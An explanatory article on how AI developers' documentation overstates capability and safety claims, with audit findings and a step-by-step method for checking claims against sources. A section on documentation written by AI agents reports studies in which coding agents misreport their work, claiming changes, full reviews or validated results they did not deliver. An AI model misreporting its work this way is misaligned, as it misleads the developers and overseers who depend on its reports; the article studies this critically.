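# Overstated safety and capability claims in AI project documentation: how they arise, how reviewers check them, and what honest disclosure requires

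## AI project documents and what makes a claim overstated

A claim in AI project documentation is overstated when it describes a system's abilities or safety more strongly or more broadly than the developer's evidence supports. Readers of these documents often have little other information about the system. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, or a regulator asking whether a product is dangerous, usually starts from the developer's own description. Researchers who read these descriptions in bulk find many overstated claims.

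Here, a claim is a single statement in a document that could turn out to be true or false. A reviewer can test "the assistant refuses requests for computer viruses" but not "Safety is in our DNA." A model is the trained program, such as the language model that writes a chatbot's answers. A system is the model together with the instructions, tools, filters and interface that developers put around it.

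### Who writes the documents, and who checks them

The most basic of these documents is the README, a text file on the front page of a project's repository, the online folder that holds its code. According to *About the repository README file*, a help page from the code-hosting company GitHub, a README usually explains what the project does, why it is useful, how to start, where to get help and who maintains it. The chapter on landing pages in The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, also advises maintainers to "hook potential contributors and users by showing the value of your project". A README therefore serves as both manual and advertisement, and maintainers can publish it without showing it to anyone first.

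Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a more disciplined format, the model card, in which a model's maker describes its intended uses, test results and limits in one or two pages. They asked makers to name the model's version, list uses outside the intended ones, explain their choice of test data, and break results down by whatever changes performance, such as the lighting for a face detector. The cards were meant for policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions as well as engineers. They acknowledged as a weakness that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)".

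Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, displays a repository's README file as its model card, according to the site's *Model Cards*. Hugging Face does not require developers to publish a card, and its guide to evaluation notes that the scores on a card often come from the model's own author. These scores are usually results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score gets a "verified" badge only if the test ran on the company's own computing service. Anyone may submit other scores, which the site shows without the badge. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) lists tools that help fill in cards by compiling the required information or extracting it from a model's repository. Extraction can carry mistakes from the repository into the card.

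A system card is a longer document on a released AI system, including its safety tests and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises along the whole chain from data to model to product. For example, the same language model may power a document search tool and a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, but only the agent can give away the company's money. Developers do not use the names consistently. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, a model card for an image classifier and dated addenda to earlier cards side by side, so readers have to check what each document covers rather than rely on its title. The developer writes the card and decides when to publish it. Some cards include results from outside testers, but *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay from The AI Research Center,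 notes that a system card commonly remains the developer's own account, and that discussing safety does not make it independent assurance.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit the most severe risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the AI company Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, 11 other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea. Frameworks usually rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act.

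A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, separately from model releases. Its own experts draft the report, colleagues look for gaps, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. Anthropic redacts some information from the public version, usually for confidentiality, and promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

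An outside reviewer is a person or organization that assesses a developer's claims and is not employed by the developer. Anthropic requires itself to bring one in when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version cannot judge its conclusions. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days of receiving the report, so the company can publish the report before the review is finished.

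Companies use product pages to sell their systems. Marketing staff usually write these pages, and the company does any checking before publication itself. Many sentences on the pages are drawn from longer documents. Anthropic (2026), for instance, condenses its system cards into short summaries on its Transparency Hub, with links to the originals. Such summaries help busy readers, but they can easily leave out qualifications. Documents can also fall out of date as products change. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation scattered across READMEs, cards and blog posts, which developers rarely revise after a major capability update.

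### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company sells a filter for scam text messages and writes on its product page, "Our filter catches 92% of scam texts." The statement is what the company asserts, that the filter catches scams. The strength is how much the company claims and how firmly, which here is 92% without a qualifier such as "about" or "in our tests". The scope is the set of versions, users, languages, tasks and conditions the claim is supposed to cover. The company names none, so a reader will take the claim to cover every scam text that any customer receives. The evidence is whatever the company can show in support.

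A claim is overstated when its evidence supports only a weaker or narrower version of it. Suppose a product page says that a filter catches 92% of scam texts, and the only evidence is one test. In March, staff ran version 2 of the filter, at its strictest setting, on 400 English texts that one bank's customers had received, half of them scams. The filter caught 184 of the 200 scams, or 92%, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 200 genuine texts, a false-positive rate of 6%. The number on the product page is correct, but the claim is overstated because it leaves out the conditions of the test. The company could defend this version: "In a March test on 200 English scam texts sent to one bank's customers, version 2 caught 92% at its strictest setting and wrongly flagged 6% of genuine texts."

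*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines overstatement in research papers as wording that amplifies a claim beyond what the paper's evidence supports, and notes that such claims are rarely outright false. It illustrates this with two wordings of a finding about how a training method changes a model's internal representations of sentences. "Formally prove" overstates the finding because the researchers ran experiments and proved no theorem, while "our observations suggest" fits the same experiments.

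Some developers state how strong their claims are, so reviewers can check each claim against its stated strength. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the catastrophic harm if pervasive misalignment did go undetected.

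The evidence for a benchmark score has to include the test setup, meaning everything besides the model that affects the score, such as prompts, tools, the number of tries, and the time and money allowed. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* illustrates this with an invented result, "82 percent accuracy." A reader can do little with that figure until the developer also gives the data, the scoring method, the model version, the settings, and the date.

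Reviewers look for the primary source, the page where the people who produced a result first reported it. They then do a support check, reading a cited source to see whether it establishes the claim at the stated strength and scope. Finally, they give the claim a verdict, a label such as "supported" or "overstated".

### Ways to exceed the evidence

The scam filter illustrates the usual faults. Every sentence in the middle column is invented, and the company's only evidence is the March test unless the last column lists more.

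| Fault | What the company writes | Where the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope than the test | "The filter catches 92% of scam texts in 30 languages." | Staff tested English only. |
| Stronger wording | "Tests prove that our customers are safe from scams." | The filter missed 16 scams out of 200. |
| Missing condition | "The filter catches 92% of scam texts." | Staff used the strictest setting, and customers get a looser one by default. |
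| Outdated result | "Version 4 catches 92% of English scam texts." | Staff tested version 2 and never repeated the test. |
| A source that does not match | "University researchers found that we catch more scams than any rival." | The researchers compared only the speed of the filters. |
| A plan stated as a fact | "A trained specialist reviews every text we flag." | The company hopes to hire specialists next year. |
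| False precision | "The filter catches exactly 92.0% of scam texts." | With only 200 scams in the test, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 87% to 95%. |

Real sentences often combine several of these.

AI developers and their readers easily lose track of a claim's scope because one name can cover several things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards against risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a claim that "the model" refuses such tasks is incomplete unless it names the configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the company generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation running in parallel, and that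 the results come from offline tests except where noted. This shortcut is reasonable and openly disclosed, but a journalist or reseller who then writes that OpenAI ran all of these tests on Pro with live users has widened the claim's scope.

Writers can also overstate a result by leaving out its conditions or date. In the card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI plots performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model uses on a problem. Quoting only the highest score leaves out the reasoning effort used to reach it. The company also warns that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may vary slightly from those in previous cards, so even a correctly copied number can become outdated. A result can also become outdated when the model stays the same. If a developer gives a chatbot access to the web, for example, earlier tests no longer cover the product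 that customers use.

Plans are most easily misstated as facts in safety documents, where developers describe both what they do now and what they intend to do, sometimes on the same page. Anthropic describes the aims in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", so a writer who lists them as measures in place overstates what Anthropic has done. A claim to follow a framework also needs a version and a date. Anthropic's (2026) log of its own policy lists version 3.0 as taking effect on February 24, 2026 and version 3.3 on May 26, and version 3.4 followed on July 8.

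### Overstatement, error and deceit

A claim is overstated when it is stronger than its evidence supports, and a reviewer can establish this by comparing the two. Whether a statement is a lie or an honest error depends on what the writer believed. A writer who lies asserts something they believe is false so that others will believe it. In an honest error, the writer believes a statement that is wrong, such as when someone types 29 for 92 or, as Anthropic (2026) did in one system card and later corrected, describes a change in grading that the published scores did not yet reflect.

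The same overstated sentence can result from carelessness or deception. If the filter company's marketing team never saw the test record and left out "at its strictest setting" in good faith, the team was careless. If the team knew that customers would get the looser setting and left the words out so that nobody would ask, it was deceiving them. A company can also lie without claiming more than its stated evidence supports. If staff had invented the March test, the careful version of the claim would still match the stated evidence.

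Mitchell and colleagues doubted that standards for model cards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading results, "whether intended or unintended", and wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards. A reviewer who has only the documents should report a mismatch between a claim and its evidence without judging the motive, because an accusation of lying requires other evidence, such as internal messages.

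Two terms from law and business apply to both sides of this distinction. Substantiation is the legal duty to hold adequate evidence for an advertising claim before making it, so the filter company is judged on the evidence it had when it published the page. AI washing means making false or exaggerated statements about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. It covers both a firm that sells a plain list of banned words as "AI" and one that inflates a real model's score.

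### Claims that err the other way

Developers also make understatements. When they understate a danger, they are usually overstating safety. For example, if the filter company advertises the 184 scams it caught but leaves out the 12 genuine texts it blocked, it both plays down a harm and oversells the product.

Understating a model's capabilities can do more damage than overstating them, because developers argue for safety partly from what a model cannot do. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic expects that an early argument against sabotage by AI systems may "rely heavily on capability limitations". If testers gave the model too few tries or poor tools, its score will be too low, and a safety argument based on that score will contain the same error.

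A developer may gain from an error in either direction. High scores attract customers and investors. A low estimate can keep a model under a threshold that would trigger extra duties. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, crossing the threshold for automated AI research is one of two conditions that together make an outside review mandatory. Emphasizing danger can also help a developer, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds powerful. These pressures can affect a single document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, suggests that Anthropic overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and, in the same card, understated how serious some declines in safety were.

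A less obvious way for developers to play down a danger is to call their own risk small because rivals' models already pose the same one. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging in its risk reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds relatively little to the total.

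## How often published claims lack support, and why

Researchers who audit AI developers' documents keep finding that readers can confirm only a minority of the claims. The percentage varies a good deal between audits, mostly because the researchers asked different questions about each claim.

### What the audits found

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether an outsider could validate a claim using only what the developer had released alongside it. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had described the test procedure incompletely, or outsiders had no access to the material they would need to judge the test. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and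 61 claims are too few to give a precise percentage. A random sample of that size with the same result would be compatible with a true share from about 13% to 33%.

In *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University project that tests many companies' language models in the same way. On a three-point scale designed to align with the policy of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the remaining 41.8% in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

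Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the 38.1% figure, calculated by bootstrapping, which recalculates the share on many random resamples of the same claims. The range reflects chance in which claims were sampled, but not disagreement about what "well supported" means or the choice of documents. That choice matters because the sample includes HELM reports, which Stanford researchers write about other people's models. If the claims in those reports are better supported than those on the model cards, then the well-supported share of developers' own claims is below 38.1%.

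Public buyers often ask vendors for evidence but get little of it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a form of 23 open questions for companies that sell AI to government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments separate from the research centre GovAI, wrote the form. On 21 of the 39 forms, the vendor reported no performance results, although the form asks for them. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number.

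Some vendors gave a number but not the test behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None reported results on a public dataset. Others answered the performance question with business benefits, such as time saved on writing reports. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen forms earned the top mark for describing uses and limits, while 22 earned the lowest mark for describing training data. These scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a vendor with excellent test results that filled in the form carelessly would score as badly as one that had never run a test.

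Long documents can be vague too. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues extracted 74 claims from the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025 (*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, 2026). They then inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed intended to meet, such as resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. They had to define "safeguard" and "violent attack" themselves, because the card did not.

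OpenAI's evidence was very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned one requirement, that GPT-5 should have little or no dangerous chemical or biological capability. The requirement that GPT-5 should be fair rested on one claim, which reported scores from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and OpenAI did not explain in the card what it meant by fairness. A requirement about users' emotional dependence rested on a plan for further research, which no test result could confirm. OpenAI discussed chemical and biological weapons together, but it offered several kinds of evidence on biology, while its case on chemistry relied on one threshold assessment and on the safeguards working.

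The 22 requirements are the researchers' reconstruction rather than OpenAI's wording, so another team might have drawn up a different list and found different gaps. Khuu and colleagues also studied only one card this closely, though they consider the results consistent with their earlier, preliminary work on cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Unverifiable claims and false claims

Chaudhury's 21% and Mahule's 38.1% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether outsiders could check a claim, and Mahule asked how well its author had backed it. A developer that publishes detailed results from a private test has backed its claim, but nobody else can rerun the test. Chaudhury also looked at disclosures from leading AI companies, while many Hugging Face cards come from small teams or individuals. Mahule's figure also depends on the cut-off,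 and would have been 79.9% if the middle rating had counted as support.

Neither figure measures how many claims are false. A company that sells diagnostic software may make a true accuracy claim that outsiders can't verify, because the company tested the software thoroughly on patient records it cannot legally publish. Another developer may publish its code, data and settings alongside a score of 90%, but anyone who reruns the test may get 70%. A careful reviewer would mark the first claim "cannot be checked" and the second "contradicted".

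Checking whether a reported score is right requires repeating the test. The research group Epoch AI does this for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, and compares its own runs under standard conditions with the scores developers give in papers, blog posts and documentation. This works only when the benchmark is public and outsiders can use the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research on models that people download and run themselves, which found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent use.

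Scores can also differ without anyone being wrong. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores diverged by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%. However, the study applied the same threshold to every benchmark and ignored chance variation, and the organisations often used different test setups. The rate also depends heavily on what is counted, since only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs reported by more than one party diverged.

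### Why wording outruns evidence

Several pressures lead developers to claim more in their documentation than their evidence supports. Researchers have found signs of each, but none of the audits above measured how much each one contributes.

Developers usually test their own systems, decide which results to publish and write the interpretation. A team that runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the best three can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that selective reporting can make even rigorous evaluations misleading, and that companies have strong incentives to influence what evaluators report. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical blog post from AI Lab Watch, argues that no accountability mechanism shows whether companies ran their tests well, and that outside tests sometimes suggest stronger capabilities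 than the companies' own tests do.

Vendors spoke openly to Kuehnert and colleagues about the commercial motive. The GovAI Coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor hoped for "any exposure, especially for small companies". The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate. Some buyers do not press for evidence either. A finance specialist in one city's management did not want to get technical and cared whether the product solved the problem.

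Conditions also get lost as a result passes between writers. An engineer's test log records the model version, the settings and the number of tries. The person who writes the model card keeps the score and perhaps a line about the setup. Someone in marketing, who needs a short sentence for the product page, keeps only the score. Each may be shortening in good faith for a different reader. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which sounds like a score on a whole mathematics benchmark. They trace it to accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, in a collection of tests run by Artificial Analysis.

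The last step is often to infer a general ability from a test result. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief, describes companies that test their systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding". Its main example is GPQA, which it treats as a rigorous test. It attributes the exaggeration to how people interpret and market the scores.

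Developers can easily omit conditions because they share no fixed standard for reporting results. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. In 96.5% of cases at least one was missing, most often the cap on the length of the model's answers or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For benchmarks of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, nobody had recorded the plan or the limits of the test. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers supplied none. Some settings may be missing because the researchers drew partly on leaderboards, which often list little besides the score.

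Model cards on Hugging Face are often missing or incomplete. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that over 31% of the site's software-engineering models had no card in March 2025, and only 5.55% had evaluation results, often on different benchmarks. Of the 100 cards examined for *AI Transparency Atlas*, more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings). Developers choose both what to report and how to measure it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* cites a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

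Claims can also lack support because a system has changed since its documentation was written, or because the documentation was copied from another model. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* cites research showing that model cards within a family of related models tend to get shorter and to rely more on templates or automatic text. If a developer adapts a model and copies its card, the test results on the card still describe the original model. Reuel and colleagues included a field for whether a model or benchmark is still in use or has a successor, and found it empty throughout their data. The field is new and voluntary, so developers had little chance to fill it in, but readers cannot easily spot an old result without that information.

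Confidential evidence makes overstatement harder to catch. Khuu and colleagues point out that much of the sensitive content in OpenAI's benchmarks for GPT-5, and the code for running them, remains confidential. OpenAI also relied on a test with "12 independent PhD experts" without naming them or explaining why it withheld their names. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a published test about weapons could help someone build one, but it leaves readers unable to tell careful claims from inflated ones. In *Don’t Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that competition tempts developers to misrepresent their systems' performance, and that restricted access makes this easier.

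Thresholds can distort claims by giving developers a reason to prefer one reading of a result. A developer might promise to add costly security measures once its model solves half the tasks in a hacking test. The model solves 48%, but three of its failures happened because a tool crashed, and it might have solved a few more tasks with extra tries. Staff have to decide whether to rerun those tasks and how many tries to allow. They could defend either accepting the score or testing further, but further testing could push the score to the threshold and delay the release. Staff under that pressure are more likely to accept the 48% and write that the model "does not reach the threshold", which sounds far more certain than the test was.

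The evidence that thresholds have this effect is mostly indirect. AI Lab Watch wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. If a company does not state its rule before the test, readers cannot tell whether it based its conclusion on the result or on the consequences of crossing the threshold.

### Documentation that AI agents write

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on a person's instructions. They also describe what they did, and developers who do not read the code depend on those descriptions. An agent's false claim that a test passed can easily end up in a project's release notes or README.

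Three studies compared what AI agents said about their work with a record of what they did. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the reports that agents gave developers in real working sessions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files and recording which files they opened.

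| Study | Text examined | How the researchers checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 23,247 pull request descriptions | A formula compared the description with the changed files | 1.7% clearly did not match the code |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | People compared the report with the session's records | 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim |
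| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 file reviews | Software logged the files, and a language model judged the report | 54.6% left files unread and either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap |

The methods explain much of the difference. Gong and colleagues' formula checks, for example, whether the description is long enough for the size of the change, and whether an agent that mentions tests has altered any test files. It cannot detect a false statement about how the code behaves. In a comparison with 600 hand-labelled pull requests, it caught 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false positives. The mismatch rate also varied between agents, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

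Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes it had made. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, against 80.0% of the others. This does not prove that bad descriptions cause rejections, because an agent that fails to do the work may produce both a false description and a change that maintainers would reject anyway.

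Yang and colleagues found that AI agents make the same mistakes as human authors. One agent repaired a plugin, tested it against a stand-in for the real service, and reported that it should "start normally", but the plugin hung when the user tried it. Another agent described a live system as "deployed and healthy" based on a check of an older version. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. The collection includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents subtler ones. Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records, and they do not automatically treat the second kind as false.

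The tests by Smyth and colleagues used only five artificial scenarios, but they were lenient. An agent counted as having read a file if it saw one line unique to that file, every set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once, and nobody pressured the agents to claim success. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and the final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

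When agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate it. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on software projects with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong. In one of the nine, the model Qwen3.6 described its research tool as validated, with every citation working, one round after a grader had told it that no citations matched. A reviewer can therefore trust an agent's admission of failure more than its report of success.

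Training may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues note that current training rewards may favour working code and answers that sound complete, because honesty about the work is harder to measure. An agent trained this way has an incentive to overstate its work, much as a vendor does, even if nobody intended it.

Users also often complain about inaccurate reports. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Smyth and colleagues analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that inaccurate reports made up 22.58% of the problems they identified. Chat logs can be incomplete, however, since an agent may edit files or run tools without leaving a trace in the log, and a session may end before the agent has finished.

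### The developers' side

Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues practical reasons for saying little. Anything they write to a US public agency may become public under freedom of information laws. One vendor said "Everything's FOIAed" and worried that competitors would read it. Another would not describe the company's methods on the form because "that's our edge". Some vendors could not have answered because they build products on models from companies such as OpenAI and have never seen the training data.

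Documentation also takes time. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that new forms and checklists duplicate work developers already do for model and system cards, and that developers have seldom adopted such forms. A small team that has to choose between fixing a fault and describing the last test in detail may reasonably fix the fault and publish a thin document, but the lack of time does not justify making confident claims in it.

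Many errors are honest, and some developers look for them. An agent in Yang and colleagues' sample reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 when it had only grown to 10, an error that benefited no one. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores its models for "false completion claims" in system cards, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the faults it found in GPT-5.6. Most of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, partly because it would help good products stand out. One agency official recalled a vendor that answered candidly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. Buyers who ask in private may therefore learn what a vendor would leave out of a public form.

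## Listing a document's claims and tracing each to its source

A reviewer can check most of a document's claims by hand, with a spreadsheet and a web browser. Software can now do parts of the job, but a reviewer who doesn't know the manual steps will struggle to judge its output.

Take an invented example. Volunteers maintain an open-source filter that screens messages to a chatbot and blocks harmful requests. In the README for version 1.4 they write:

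> Blocks 99.2% of harmful requests and outperforms every commercial filter. Independently audited and recommended by a national standards body. Safe for children. Built for a kinder internet.

Each half of the first two sentences has its own link. The last two sentences have none.

### Fixing the version and listing the claims

Maintainers can edit a README at any time, so the reviewer first saves a copy and notes its version number, date and commit ID. Otherwise, if the maintainers reworded a sentence during the review, nobody could tell later which wording the verdict applied to.

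Reviewers also need to record the version and date of each document a README cites. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, started from a research dossier that dated OpenAI's safety framework to 18 September 2025 and relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's. Samadi then opened the originals and found that OpenAI's listed its last update as 15 April 2025 and that Google DeepMind had since published version 3.1. A reviewer who trusted the dossier could have criticized Google DeepMind for a rule it had already replaced.

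Next, the reviewer splits the sentences into single claims, because one sentence can join a well-supported claim to a poorly supported one, and a single verdict would hide the difference. The first two sentences of the README contain two claims each, and "Safe for children" is a fifth claim. "Built for a kinder internet" is a slogan, since nothing could show it to be false.

Real documents are harder to split into claims. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, listed the claims about three safety areas in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Software proposed candidates, people checked them, and 56 claims remained. Anthropic wrote in a single sentence that Claude declines some questions it has enough information to answer, that this makes it less informative, and that it does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs.

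Anthropic was discussing results on BBQ, the social bias benchmark. Moshood and colleagues read the last part of the sentence as a claim about Claude's outputs in general, and they counted a response listing ethnic slurs as evidence against it. A reader who thought the sentence covered only BBQ would reject that evidence. The narrower reading seems fairer to Anthropic, but the reviewer should record which reading they use, because the verdict may depend on it.

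A link may also support only part of a sentence. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) normally take a citation to cover the clause or clauses just before it, and they set aside examples, comparisons or generalizations the writer has added. Suppose the maintainers had linked their test after "blocks 99.2% of harmful requests" and continued "so schools can run it unattended". The test could support the percentage, but the advice to schools would be a separate claim.

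The reviewer should finish the list before judging any claim on it, to avoid picking out the sentences that will look worst. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. The auditors decided in advance which kinds of document to search and which words would qualify a sentence as such a claim. They froze the resulting list of 17 claims before working out any verdicts.

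### Sorting and ranking the claims

Different kinds of claim need different evidence. To check a claim about what a system can do, the reviewer needs a test and its setup. For a comparison, the reviewer also needs the names of the competing systems and proof that all of them were tested under the same conditions. The best evidence for a process claim, such as a claim that an audit took place, is a record from whoever did the work. A promise shows only what a developer intends. Samadi examined OpenAI's commitment to publish information about its tests and safeguards for major releases, and judged it good evidence that OpenAI has a disclosure policy, but no evidence that outsiders had verified any particular model's safeguards.

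Safety claims are easy to confuse with capability claims. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that testers measure capability by getting a model to do as much as it can, and safety by watching how a system behaves when someone tries to misuse it. A model can be dangerously capable while the product around it is well protected. If the developer publishes only results with the safeguards switched on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the rest of the system. The README's 99.2% could have the same problem, because it might include requests that the filter let through and the chatbot then refused.

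The reviewer then ranks the claims by what a reader might do on the strength of each.

| Rank | Claim | Kind | What a reader might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (E) "Safe for children" | Safety | A school gives pupils a chatbot with no other protection. |
| 2 | (A) "Blocks 99.2% of harmful requests" | Safety | A company stops having staff review conversations. |
| 3 | (C) "Independently audited" | Process | A security team skips its own review of the code. |
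| 4 | (D) "Recommended by a national standards body" | Process | A public agency treats the filter as approved. |
| 5 | (B) "Outperforms every commercial filter" | Comparison | A customer cancels a paid service. |

The order is a matter of judgement, and an agency that buys only recommended products would put D first. A reviewer with one afternoon should spend most of it on the claims at the top of the list, even though they are often the hardest to check. Moshood and colleagues judged that outsiders could test only 29 of their 56 claims by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned internal matters or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

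### Opening the source

For each claim with a link, the reviewer first checks that the source exists. Writers who use language models sometimes cite papers that the model invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large audits of such citations in academic papers. One of them, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), estimated that about 147,000 non-existent citations appeared in four collections of papers in 2025. The rate ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology site bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science.

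The other audit found only 4,046 invented references among about 97 million in biomedical papers. This rate is far lower, probably in part because the auditors checked only references that carried a standard identifier. Invented references also spread into the databases that researchers search, so a title in a search index may belong to a paper that doesn't exist, and the reviewer has to open the paper itself. A dead link is much weaker evidence of an invented source than a missing paper is, because the owner may have moved the page, and an archived copy often survives.

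The reviewer then compares the title, author, date and version to check that the source is the one the writer named. In the README, link A opens the project's own test log, link B a comparison with commercial filters, link C a security firm's audit report, and link D a page on the standards body's real website. A reviewer who stopped here would approve four of the five claims.

The reviewer next looks for the primary source. Some citations, which researchers call empty citations, point to an article that only repeats a result from somewhere else. Four studies in ecology and polar research found that between 4% and 9% of citations were empty, according to Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*. The writer who repeated the result may have dropped a condition or misread a number, and the reviewer can find such errors only by checking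 the original. For claim A, the test log is the primary source. If the maintainers had linked a blog post about the test, the reviewer would have had to find the log.

### Checking that the source supports the claim

The support check takes the most time, because the reviewer has to find the passage where the result appears.

Many reviewers stop at the abstract or summary, where authors tend to drop their qualifications. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to examine a paper on a quantum computing method. The paper's methods sections referred to the "best-performing instance", but its abstract and conclusion presented such results as general. The reported speed-up of as much as 80 times over a standard program came from a single outlier, and the median was about 5 to 7 times. Du and colleagues had no expertise in quantum computing, so their view of the physics deserves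 some caution, but a reviewer needs little physics to compare an abstract with a methods section.

A label can leave out as much as an abstract can. In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "medium". According to Samadi, the text results only "marginally" crossed the line between low and medium risk, and the voice results stayed below it.

The log for claim A begins with "99.2% of harmful requests blocked", which matches the README exactly. The maintainers record further down that they tested version 1.0 on 500 prompts, all in English. They tested two commercial filters in the comparison behind claim B. The firm that did the audit in claim C examined only the project's web server. The standards body's page cited for claim D gives general advice on choosing filters and names no product.

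### How often people misstate their sources

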